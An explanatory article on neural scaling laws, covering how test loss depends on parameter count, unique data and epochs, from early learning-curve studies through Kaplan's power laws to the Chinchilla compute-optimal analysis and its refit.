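# How deep learning test loss scales with model size, data and training epochs, and what large sweep datasets show

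## What is measured: loss, parameters, data and epochs

A neural scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates a trained neural network's prediction error to the resources used to train it. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes these numbers step by step until the function's predictions fit a set of examples. Researchers have measured how the error changes with the number of parameters, the amount of distinct training data, and the number of passes through that data. Most of the measurements come from language models, which predict the next piece of a text. The rest come from small networks trained on ordinary tables of data, which take so little compute to train that millions of runs are feasible.

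Much of the interest in how loss scales comes from the need to plan large training runs. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) notes that a developer can usually afford to train a very large language model only once, which rules out trial and error at full size. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) describes the alternative, which is to train many small models, fit a formula to their errors, and forecast the large model's error before committing the compute. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The remainder included spending on scaling experiments, synthetic data generation and basic research.

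### Loss

The loss is the average error of the network's predictions. For a language model, software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss at that position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5, 2.30 when p is 0.1 and 4.61 when p is 0.01. The average over many positions is the cross-entropy loss, measured in nats.

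*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave every token equal probability would have a loss of about 10.8 nats. When the loss falls by 0.1 nats, the geometric mean of the probability given to the right token rises by roughly a tenth. Changing the vocabulary or tokenization rescales the loss, so losses from studies with different tokenizers cannot be compared directly. For the same reason, Kaplan and colleagues attach no fundamental meaning to some of their fitted constants. Classifiers use the same loss formula over classes, while networks that predict a quantity commonly use squared error.

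Training loss is the loss on the examples that the network learns from. Test loss, which many papers call validation loss, is the loss on examples held back from training. Scaling laws are meant to predict test loss. Kaplan and colleagues reserved about 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens for testing. When no example repeats, training and test loss are nearly equal, because each batch is new to the model when it is scored. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore used smoothed training loss as an estimate of test loss. This estimate fails when data repeats, since the model may reach a low training loss by memorizing the examples.

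### Parameters, data and compute

N is the number of trainable parameters. Some papers leave out the embedding table, which turns each token in a language model's vocabulary into a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues excluded it because the trends came out cleaner, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues counted everything. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference. For a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, N without embeddings is about 12 times the number of layers times the square of the width. With 2 layers and a width of 128, that gives about 0.4 million parameters, while the embedding table for 50,257 tokens holds 6.4 million. With 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the figures are 1.47 billion and 80 million. Including the table therefore makes N about 17 times larger for the small model but only about 5% larger for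 the large one. This matters because the smallest models are at one end of every fitted line and influence its slope.

Data needs three symbols. U is the number of distinct training examples or tokens, R is the number of passes over them (epochs), and D is the total number processed, repeats included:

D = R × U

Suppose a team has trained a model on one pass through 100 million tokens and wants to quadruple the data. It can collect another 300 million tokens and read all 400 million once, or it can read the original 100 million four times. Both plans have D = 400 million and take the same compute. The first quadruples U, while the second leaves U unchanged and raises R from 1 to 4. The two models may end up with different test losses, and the size of the difference has to be measured. Outside language, R can be much larger. It is 3,000 in the main sweep of BUTTER, a dataset of small-network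 training runs.

Notation differs between papers. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, count only the repetitions after the first pass, so zero repetitions in their notation is R = 1 here. Lovelace and colleagues do the same, as does *Scaling Collider Event Generation with Residual-Quantized Tokens* (2026), which covers models of particle collisions. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses E for epochs, though most of the literature reserves it for the floor of the loss. The symbol that confuses the most readers is D, which Kaplan and colleagues use for the size of the dataset (U here) and Hoffmann and colleagues use for tokens processed.

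Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in a training run. For a transformer language model it is about 6ND. For each token, making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating how to correct the weights takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens (D/N = 20 tokens per parameter) needs about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. Because the formula uses D rather than U, a repeated token takes as much compute as a new one.

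The recipe is everything else that a team holds fixed while these resources vary. It includes the architecture, optimizer (the rule for updating the weights), batch size, learning rate (the size of each update) and its schedule, and regularization (any technique that discourages the network from memorizing). In *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of more than 50 scaling papers, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) warn that the training setup, the choice of equation and the method of fitting it can all affect the fitted law.

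### A power law with a floor

Of the papers in that survey, 45 describe their trends with a power law. In a power law, multiplying the resource by a fixed factor always multiplies the other quantity by a fixed factor. The version most used for loss adds a floor:

L = E + A/N^α

Here E is the irreducible loss, the value that L approaches as N grows without limit, and A/N^α is the reducible loss. The exponent α sets how fast the reducible loss shrinks as N grows. For text, E is above zero because no model, however large, could always predict the next word. The same formula can be used with data or compute in place of N, and the Chinchilla law of Hoffmann and colleagues adds a second term of the same form for D.

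Take α = 0.3. Doubling N multiplies the reducible loss by 2^−0.3, or 0.81, and so removes about 19 percent of it. Halving the reducible loss requires N to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.3), which is almost exactly ten. Now add invented values, a floor of 1.70 and a loss of 2.70 at 100 million parameters:

| Parameters | Reducible loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.00 | 2.70 |
| 200 million | 0.81 | 2.51 |
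| 1 billion | 0.50 | 2.20 |
| 10 billion | 0.25 | 1.95 |
| 100 billion | 0.13 | 1.83 |

The first doubling lowers the test loss by 0.19. A doubling from 100 billion would lower it by only 0.024, about the same size as the variation that Kaplan and colleagues estimate between runs that differ only in their random seed, roughly 0.02.

Taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log A − α log N, a straight line with slope −α on log-log axes. The line is straight only after subtracting the floor E, which cannot be observed directly and has to be fitted along with A and α. A pure power law, which has no floor, drawn through the invented losses at 100 million and 1 billion parameters has an exponent of about 0.09 instead of 0.3. At 100 billion parameters it predicts a loss of 1.46, which is below the floor. Exponents from formulas with and without a floor are therefore different quantities. Kaplan and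 colleagues fitted no floor, although they noted that their curves must eventually flatten.

The floor also depends on what is held fixed. If every model in an experiment trains on the same modest dataset, the loss levels off at a value that includes the extra loss from having so little data, and a fit in N alone includes that extra loss in its constant. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) shows this in its notation by writing the loss as a function of N with a subscript for the fixed D. Theory also does not imply that one exponent holds at every scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, presents the power law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between regimes.

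### Overfitting, and which loss a study reports

When a network trains on the same examples for many epochs, its training loss keeps falling, partly because it memorizes details that do not recur elsewhere. Test loss also falls at first, but it can reach a minimum and then rise while training loss continues to fall, which is overfitting. Suppose test loss is 4.0 after one epoch, 3.7 after two, 3.5 after four, 3.6 after eight and 4.1 after sixteen. The final loss, 4.1, is worse than the loss after a single epoch. The lowest loss, 3.5, shows what the dataset could support if training stopped after four epochs, in which case the last twelve wasted compute.

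Early stopping means checking the test loss during training and, once it no longer improves, either halting or going back to the best saved weights. This gives a loss close to the lowest. Kaplan and colleagues used early stopping in their experiments with limited data. Muennighoff and colleagues did not, because they wanted to see how far overfitting would go. They report the final loss, as do Lovelace and colleagues. Tripp, Perr-Sauer and colleagues (2022), in *The BUTTER Zone*, plot the minimum test loss and the epoch at which it occurs. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, compare the final loss of ordinary left-to-right models with the best loss across epochs of diffusion models, which learn by filling in masked tokens. They tuned the number of epochs for the left-to-right models, so the final loss of those models should be near their lowest.

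Choosing between the lowest loss so far and the final loss affects which formula is suitable, as well as the numbers reported. The lowest loss so far can never rise as a run gets longer, so a curve that only falls and flattens may describe it well. The final loss can rise with longer training, so its formula needs a term that allows for an increase.

Fu and Zhan (2026), in *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, argue for using the lowest loss each run reaches. They trained small language models to match search queries with passages, and continued each run in their main grid past its minimum loss. In a separate check on one of the models, varying the learning rate across five values moved the lowest loss by only 0.021 on average, compared with 0.656 from changing the amount of unique data. Loss at a fixed step depended far more on the learning rate than the lowest loss did. This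 is a good argument for using the lowest loss when making small updates to already trained models, as they did, but it may not carry over to training from scratch.

Test loss sometimes rises and later falls again, a pattern known as double descent, so a rule that stops training at the first rise would miss the second fall. The lowest loss also depends on the planned length of the run, because most language-model recipes lower the learning rate gradually over that length. Halfway through, the rate is still high, and the loss is worse than that of a run planned to end there. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that treating these mid-run losses as the results of shorter runs understates what a model can do with less data. The lowest loss in a long run may therefore be higher than a well-planned shorter run would have reached.

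### The designs of the studies

Whether researchers can separate the effects of N, U and R depends on which runs they make. A sweep is a set of runs that systematically varies chosen settings.

| Design | What the researchers do | What it can identify |
|---|---|---|
| One resource varied | Change N, U or training length and hold the rest fixed | The slope in that resource, at the chosen values of the others |
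| Fixed compute | Hold C fixed and trade N against D, which traces an isoFLOP curve | The model size with the lowest loss for that budget |
| Crossed grid | Train every combination of several N with several U or D | Whether the gain from more data depends on model size |
| Repeated data | Raise R at fixed U, or lower U at fixed D | The worth of another pass compared with fresh data |
| Factorial sweep | Cross many settings, parts of the recipe included, often with several seeds | Whether a trend survives changes of recipe, and how much chance contributes |
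| Re-analysis | Fit new formulas to runs that others have published | How far the law depends on the formula, the selection of runs and the fitting method |
| Forecast of a held-out run | Fit small runs, then predict a larger one kept out of the fit | The error of extrapolation over that distance |

If every model in a study trained on 20 tokens per parameter, N and D would rise in proportion, and no fit could reliably separate the effect of too few parameters from that of too little data, however many runs the study included. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) therefore calls for runs at varied ratios, including ratios that waste compute. A crossed grid of model sizes and data budgets includes such runs by design. Unlike a single curve, it also allows a direct test of the Chinchilla law's implication that the loss gap between two data budgets is the same for small and large models.

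Forecasting held-out runs tests whether a curve can predict losses it wasn't fitted to, which a close fit doesn't guarantee. In the invented example, the power law without a floor passes exactly through both points used to fit it, but its prediction at 100 billion parameters is off by 0.36 nats. That error is larger than the entire improvement in loss from 1 to 10 billion parameters.

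## Experiments that vary one resource at a time

The claim that test loss follows a power law came from experiments that varied one resource at a time. Before deep learning, in the early 1990s, Shun-ichi Amari and other theorists derived learning curves, which relate a model's error to the number of training examples. They obtained power laws with exponents of 0.5, 1 or 2, depending on what they assumed about the problem. Measurements were scarce, and as late as 2017 Chen Sun and colleagues concluded that the accuracy of image classifiers grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. The experiments that established the power law date from 2017 to 2021. Their models were small by current standards and their training recipes are out of date, but later studies still build on their formulas.

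### Learning curves in four domains

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, ran the largest test up to that time, using roughly 50 years of GPU time. They covered machine translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. In each domain they took leading models, shuffled the training set and cut it into subsets, each about twice the size of the one before, spanning a 100- to 1,000-fold range. At every size they searched for the model with the lowest error on one fixed validation set, and in most cases they also tuned the batch size and learning rate. The resulting curve shows the error of the best model they could find for each amount of data, which differs from the curve of any single model.

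| Task | Error measured | Exponent | Reduction from doubling U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, word by word | Cross-entropy | 0.066 to 0.070 | About 5% |
| Text, character by character | Cross-entropy | 0.094 | 6% |
| Translation | Share of wrong tokens | 0.128 | 8% |
| Speech recognition | Share of wrong characters | 0.296 to 0.299 | 19% |
| Images | Share of wrong labels | 0.309 | 19% |
| Images | Cross-entropy | 0.350 | 22% |

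All of these exponents are smaller than the 0.5 or more that theory had predicted, and those for text are smaller by a factor of five or more. The exponents also depend on the error measure. Allowing the same image classifiers five guesses per picture instead of one raised the exponent from 0.309 to 0.488.

Within a domain, the exponent hardly changed with the architecture or the optimizer. Four-layer recurrent networks had about 1.5 percent higher loss than two-layer ones, and a second, quite different recurrent design had nearly the same slope as both. Changing the optimizer of the character models shifted the whole curve by about 5 percent. Hestness and colleagues concluded that a better architecture lowers the curve without making it steeper, but they tested only one to three architectures per domain.

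Hestness and colleagues divided the learning curve into three regions. In the first, the model has too little data to do better than guessing. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this region lasted until the training set had about 25 images per class, and the loss stayed near ln 1,000, or 6.9. The second is the power-law region. In the third, the curve flattens toward an irreducible error, to which mislabeled examples and true randomness in the data both contribute. They observed the third region only in toy problems, not in any of the real tasks.

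Their translation experiments also show how much an exponent depends on what a study holds fixed. The learning curves of two fixed-size models, with 17 and 48 million parameters, followed a power law plus a constant, with exponents of 0.36 and 0.30. On the same task and data, the curve through the best model at each data size had an exponent of 0.128 and no constant.

### A formula for model size and data together

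Two years later, Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, varied both resources on nine datasets, six of images and three of text. They changed N in steps of four, mostly by making the networks wider, and halved U repeatedly, which gave 42 to 49 combinations per dataset. Along each axis the error first fell as a power law and then leveled off at a value set by the other resource. The simplest formula with both properties is a sum:

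ε = a/U^α + b/N^β + c

This is the same additive form that the Chinchilla law took three years later. It fails for tiny models and datasets, where it predicts errors far worse than guessing. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore put it inside a second formula, which in real numbers reads:

error = ε₀ × ε / √(ε² + η²)

Here ε₀ is the error of random guessing and η sets where the transition occurs. When ε is much larger than η, the fraction is close to 1 and the error stays at the guessing level. When ε is much smaller than η, the fraction is close to ε/η and the error follows the sum of power laws. This envelope was chosen for convenience and has no theoretical basis.

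Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to small runs and predicting the results of larger ones. On ImageNet, they fitted it only to models with at most 1/16 of the full parameter count, trained on at most 1/8 of the images. The predictions for all larger combinations had a mean error of 4.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 4.7 percent. On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, the mean error was 0.5 percent and the standard deviation 1.7 percent. These errors are signed, so overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in the mean, and the standard deviation is a better guide to how far off a single prediction may be. The method failed when the small runs were still close to guessing, as on several of the smaller image datasets, because such runs contain almost no information about the slope. The learning rate and regularization were also the same at every size,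 so the formula describes networks that were not tuned for their scale.

### Power laws for language models

Kaplan and colleagues extended the approach to transformers over a much wider range, from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters without embeddings and from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. For models trained nearly to convergence on the full dataset, they found:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

For the data curve they trained a single model of about 700 million parameters on subsets of the text, with early stopping:

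L(U) = (5.4 × 10^13 / U)^0.095

Doubling the parameter count N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.949, a reduction of about 5 percent. The formula gives 2.83 nats at 100 million parameters and 2.68 at 200 million. Doubling the unique data instead lowers the loss by about 6 percent. Halving the loss through size alone would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters, if the power law held that far.

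The shape of the network mattered much less than its size. At a fixed N, Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, and the loss changed by only a few percent. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. But the exponent is so small that, by their formula, a model needs almost 50 percent more parameters to make up a 3 percent difference in loss. Networks with a single layer or extreme proportions did not follow the trend.

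They then trained models of many sizes on datasets of many sizes and fitted one formula to the results:

L(N, U) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_U) + U_c/U]^α_U

N_c and U_c are fitted constants, and α_N and α_U are the exponents for parameters and data. When either resource is unlimited, the formula reduces to the single-resource law for the other. The formula treats N and U differently because it assumes that the extra loss due to limited data shrinks as 1/U once U is large. Kaplan and colleagues considered this the weakest of their reasons for choosing the formula. The joint fit gave α_N = 0.076 and α_U = 0.103. The formula fit very well except on the smallest dataset, where one epoch lasted only 40 updates.

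From this formula they derived a rule for when a finite dataset causes overfitting. They accepted an increase in loss of 0.02 nats, about the difference between two random seeds, and found that staying within it requires

U ≥ 5,000 × N^0.74

By this rule, a model with 100 million parameters needs about 4 billion tokens, and one with a billion needs about 23 billion, roughly their whole dataset. A model eight times larger needs about five times as much data. The rule holds for their recipe, which used the same 10 percent dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) in every run. They did not adjust the dropout rate for small datasets or large models, where stronger regularization might have reduced the overfitting.

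A separate formula covers training time when data is unlimited:

L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10^13 / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

S is the number of updates, converted to the number that would be enough with a very large batch. The second term adds 0.31 nats to the loss after 10,000 updates and 0.05 after 100,000, whatever the size of the model. Since stopping early adds only a small amount of loss, and the same amount at every size, the formula implies that it is better to train large models briefly. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues advised making the model about five times larger and using only twice as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues later corrected this advice to increasing model size and data by roughly equal factors.

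### Why exponents differ between tasks

Kaplan and colleagues had no theory for these exponents. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues proposed one that distinguishes two kinds of scaling, which they called variance-limited and resolution-limited.

Variance-limited scaling occurs when one resource stays fixed and the other grows far beyond it. When a small network is trained on ever larger datasets, its loss approaches the best value it can reach, and the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/U, where U is the number of training examples. This happens because a training set is a random sample. The average loss over U examples fluctuates around the true average with a variance proportional to 1/U, which shifts the trained weights and the test loss by an amount of the same order as that variance. A similar argument applies to a very wide network trained on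 a small dataset, where the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/width, or 1/√N, because the parameter count N grows with the square of the width. These exponents should be the same for every dataset and architecture.

Resolution-limited scaling occurs when the other resource is effectively unlimited, as with a huge network and a growing dataset. For this case, Bahri and colleagues assume that the inputs lie on a smooth surface with d dimensions. Here d is the number of independent ways the inputs vary, which for photographs is far smaller than the number of pixels. The network fits its training examples and interpolates between them. The typical distance from a new input to the nearest training example shrinks as U^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as much data, which is 16 times as much if d is 4 and 1,024 times as much if d is 10. For a network that interpolates in nearly straight pieces,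 the loss should fall with about the fourth power of this distance, which gives an exponent of 4/d. The same reasoning works for N if each added parameter helps the network divide the surface into smaller regions. Tasks whose inputs vary in more ways should therefore have flatter curves.

Experiments on artificial data, where d can be set directly, tested the 4/d prediction. A randomly initialized "teacher" network labeled random inputs with two to nine dimensions, and "student" networks learned from datasets of different sizes. The measured scaling exponents were close to 4/d. The relationship was less clear on real images, where d has to be estimated.

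The variance-limited prediction matched the experiments better. On several image datasets, networks with about 1,000 parameters and far more training examples had data exponents close to 1. Networks trained on 100 images had width exponents close to 1 as width increased from 64 to 11,585. For the width test, Bahri and colleagues calculated the loss of an infinitely wide network and subtracted it, so they did not need to fit a loss floor.

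In two further experiments, merging the 100 classes of an image dataset into broader groups left the exponent unchanged, but adding noise to the images changed it strongly. Both results fit the idea that the exponent depends much more on the structure of the inputs than on the labels. The exponent also increased with network width until it levelled off. This qualifies the conclusion of Hestness and colleagues that architecture only shifts the curve.

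For language models, the theory is little more than a plausible explanation. Setting 4/d equal to 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but the theory concerns reducible loss, and the 0.076 comes from a formula that leaves out irreducible loss. Bahri and colleagues also showed that the exponents for N and U should be equal in linear models, but measured exponents generally differ. Rosenfeld and colleagues, for example, found 0.61 and 0.75 on ImageNet. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) adds that the two kinds of scaling occur together rather than in separate phases. At any point, the scarcer resource has the resolution-limited exponent and the more plentiful one has the variance-limited exponent. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) considers resolution-limited scaling more relevant to large models, because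 developers keep increasing both resources, and lists at least three competing explanations of it. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) says it is still unclear how such theories apply to large language models.

### Particle jets and power grids

Two studies from 2026 apply these methods to scientific data. In *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation*, Amram, Faroughy and colleagues trained transformers on jets, the narrow sprays of particles that emerge from proton collisions. Their dataset has about 180 million recorded jets. They converted each particle into one of 32,768 tokens and trained the models to predict the next token, as in a language model.

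Nine models, from 25,000 to 85 million parameters, followed a power law with a floor:

L(N) = 7.193 + 4.15/N^0.43

The 95 percent confidence interval for the exponent runs from 0.28 to 0.63. The curve is smooth, but loss falls by only about 0.05 nats from the smallest model to the largest. A model that gave every token equal probability would have a loss of 10.4 nats, so the smallest network already achieves 98 percent of the possible reduction. Amram and colleagues call the gap between the equal-probability loss and the loss floor the learnable window. It is 3.2 nats for jets and 8.7 nats for the text that Hoffmann and colleagues used, which has a vocabulary of almost the same size. Much of what happens in a jet is random and can't be predicted at any scale.

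The data curve comes from training one model on eight datasets, from 6.4 million to 8.1 billion unique tokens, and recording the lowest validation loss of each run. On the smallest dataset, the best checkpoint came after 6 of 196 planned passes (about 38 million tokens processed), and the other 190 passes only made the model worse. On a dataset of 35 million tokens, it came after 141 of 147 passes (about 4.9 billion tokens processed). With about five times as much data, the best checkpoint came after more than 20 times as many passes. The learning-rate schedule probably exaggerates this contrast, since the rate was still near its peak at the first of these checkpoints but almost zero at the second.

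The fitted data exponent of 0.74 is not very informative, because the smallest dataset largely determines it. Without that dataset, the losses span a range one-ninth as wide, and at two of the remaining sizes, the loss varies between random seeds by almost that whole range. Amram and colleagues also had to fix the loss floor at the lowest loss they had measured, because the fitted floor would otherwise have been higher.

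Li, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Physics-Aware ACOPF Surrogate Learning*, studied networks that predict the cheapest way to run a power grid's generators within the grid's physical limits. A conventional solver can calculate this, but too slowly for some uses. They trained each of six model sizes, from 100 to 671 million parameters, on each of five dataset sizes, from 48,000 to 240,000 solved cases, for a total of 30 runs with one random seed.

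| Fit, for squared error | Exponent for N | Exponent for U |
|---|---|---|
| One row or column of the grid | 1.164 | 0.843 |
| All 30 runs together | 0.949 | 0.596 |
| 95% interval of the joint fit | 0.748 to 1.157 | 0.397 to 0.811 |

Both single-axis exponents lie just above the intervals for the joint exponents. The model-size curve comes from the runs with 192,000 cases and the data curve from the runs with the largest model. Fitting only those ten runs would overestimate the benefit of scaling elsewhere on the grid. The ranges are also short, less than a factor of seven on either axis, and when Li, Dey and colleagues tried an additive formula with a floor, they could not determine its value from the runs.

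They repeated the grid with a training objective that also penalizes violations of the physical limits. For a combined score of prediction error and violations, the exponents were 0.284 and 0.292. An exponent depends on the error measure as well as the dataset, and this score differs from squared error, so comparing the two pairs of exponents does not show which objective benefits more from scale.

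### What a single curve leaves open

A curve that varies one resource cannot show how the resources interact, and extending several such curves at once can lead to contradictions. Kaplan and colleagues found a contradiction in their own results. If developers followed their advice on how to allocate compute, datasets would grow so slowly that the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss the data curve predicts for that much text. The two predictions cross at around 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, give or take a factor of ten, so at least one of them must be wrong by that scale.

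Experiments that vary the amount of data differ in how long they train on it. Rosenfeld and colleagues kept the number of epochs constant, so smaller datasets also meant fewer updates. In their image experiments, Bahri and colleagues kept the number of updates constant, so smaller datasets meant more epochs. Kaplan and colleagues continued each run until its test loss stopped falling. All three are reasonable ways to measure a data exponent, but they vary U and R in different ways, so there is no reason to expect them to give the same slope.

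Varying one resource at a time can leave a large uncertainty about the loss when both resources are scarce. For example, the test loss could be the larger of Kaplan's two predictions, L(N) and L(U), or it could follow the joint formula with the same constants. Both rules match the single-resource curves exactly, but for a model of 100 million parameters and a dataset of a billion tokens, the first predicts a loss of 2.83 and the second 3.02. This difference is larger than the improvement from doubling the model size. Only runs in which both resources are scarce can distinguish the two rules, which is why the coupled formulas that researchers have fitted since then rely on crossed grids.

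## Experiments at fixed compute and the Chinchilla law

Developers usually know the compute budget of a large training run before they choose the model, because they know how many chips they have and for how long. Since compute is about 6ND, doubling the model's size under a fixed budget halves the number of tokens it can train on. In early 2022 the largest language models had 137 to 530 billion parameters, and most had trained on about 300 billion tokens, in line with Kaplan's advice to spend extra compute mainly on size. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind tested that advice by training more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and tokens.

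### Three estimates from one set of runs

The envelope method uses whole training curves. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each four times, with planned lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16. They plotted every run's loss against the compute it had used so far. The lower envelope of these curves is the lowest loss that any run reached at each compute budget. They read off the model size and token count at 1,500 points along the envelope, and both grew as C^0.50, where C is compute. Every point came from the last 15 percent of a run, so the envelope in effect compares nearly finished runs.

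In the isoFLOP experiments, models of many sizes were trained at each of nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations, with the number of tokens set so that every run at a given budget used the same compute. For each budget, loss plotted against the logarithm of model size forms a valley. Models to the left of the lowest point are too small, and models to the right have seen too few tokens. A parabola fitted to each valley locates its lowest point. In power laws fitted to the nine lowest points, the optimal model size N grows as compute to the power 0.49, and the optimal number of tokens D grows as compute to the power 0.51.

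The direct fit pools the final losses of all these runs and describes them with one formula, the Chinchilla law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it for a finite number of updates on a finite sample. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" fitted the five constants by minimizing the Huber loss between the logarithms of predicted and measured loss, which limits the influence of outlying runs. The search started from a grid of 4,500 combinations of initial values, and the published fit was E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

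| Method | Exponent for N | 80% interval | Tokens for 175 billion parameters | Tokens for 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 0.50 | 0.488 to 0.502 | 3.7 trillion | 21.2 trillion |
| IsoFLOP | 0.49 | 0.462 to 0.534 | 4.3 trillion | 26.5 trillion |
| Direct fit | 0.46 | 0.454 to 0.455 | 12.0 trillion | 94.1 trillion |

All three exponents are far from the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues recommended. Hoffmann and colleagues considered the three comparable, but for a trillion-parameter model the envelope and isoFLOP methods give 21 to 27 tokens per parameter, while the direct fit gives 94.

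To test the general conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a lower loss on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of text, and its loss on WikiText-103 was lower by about 0.08 nats. Chinchilla also used a better optimizer, and its larger training set was more likely to contain some of the test text, so the improvement may not come entirely from the split between model size and data. A smaller comparison, at 10^21 operations, isolates the effect of that split better. For that much compute, Kaplan's formula gives an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, and the envelope method gives 2.86 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of nearly those sizes with the same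 proportions and batch size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

### Deriving the best split

The Chinchilla law gives the best split for any budget. With C fixed, D equals C/(6N), so the loss depends on N alone:

L(N) = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The loss is lowest where the derivative is zero:

αA/N^(α+1) = βB × (6/C)^β × N^(β−1)

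Multiplying both sides by N and putting D back in gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the optimum, then, adding 1 percent to the parameters lowers the loss by as much as adding 1 percent to the tokens. If the two gains differed, moving compute from one resource to the other would help. Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The two exponents add up to 1. The exponent for model size has β in its numerator, and the exponent for data has α. If β is smaller than α, the data term shrinks more slowly, so data has to grow faster than the model. If α and β are equal, the best number of tokens per parameter is 1/G² at every budget, so it depends on A and B as well as the exponents.

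Hoffmann and colleagues put Gopher's budget at 5.76 × 10^23 operations, so C/6 is 9.6 × 10^22. With the published constants, β/(α+β) is 0.28/0.62, or 0.4516, and G is 1.34. The best model for this budget therefore has about 32 billion parameters and trains on 3.0 trillion tokens, or 93 tokens per parameter. The published constants are rounded, and comments in the paper's source file give more digits, including β = 0.2849 instead of 0.28. With those, the best model has 40 billion parameters.

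Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the same formula to data recovered from the paper:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2,085.43/D^0.3658

With these constants, the exponent for N is 0.5126 and G is 0.12. The predicted best model at Gopher's compute budget now has 72 billion parameters, close to Chinchilla's size.

| Constants | Best N at 5.76 × 10^23 | Best D | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per parameter at 10^26 |
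|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, as printed | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 | 153 |
| Hoffmann, unrounded | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 | 93 |
| Besiroglu | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 | 16 |

The recommended size more than doubles between the first row and the last, but the loss hardly changes. By the refitted law, the 40-billion-parameter split has a loss only 0.003 nats higher than the 72-billion-parameter split, which is equivalent to wasting about 11 percent of the compute. Because the loss is nearly flat around the best model size, measured losses determine that size much less precisely than they determine the loss itself. Gopher was far enough from the optimum that, by the refitted law, a well-chosen split would have reached the same loss with about half the compute.

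### Refitting the law from a published figure

Hoffmann and colleagues had not released their raw losses, but one of their figures plots each run as a dot, with model size and compute on the axes and loss shown by color. Besiroglu and colleagues, at Epoch AI, converted this figure to a vector format, in which each dot is a separate object with exact coordinates and a color code. They calculated each run's model size and compute from the dot's position and its loss from the color. The color scale has 256 shades between 2 and 5 nats, which limits the precision of each loss to about 0.01 nats.

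Besiroglu and colleagues obtained 245 of the more than 400 runs this way. The five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, had losses up to 70 percent higher than other runs with similar compute, and Besiroglu and colleagues left them out of the main fit. Including them raises β from 0.37 to 0.45 and makes B almost impossible to determine, but the exponent for N stays at 0.51.

They then repeated the direct fit with the same formula, penalty and grid of starting values. The new constants matched 90 percent of the recovered losses more closely than the published ones did. E and β differed from their published values by far more than chance would explain, while A, B and α did not.

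Part of the mismatch came from rounding. At 100 billion tokens, rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 makes the data term 13 percent too large, which adds about 0.04 nats to the predicted loss. Using the unrounded constants closes most of the gap in fit but leaves the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters about three times too high.

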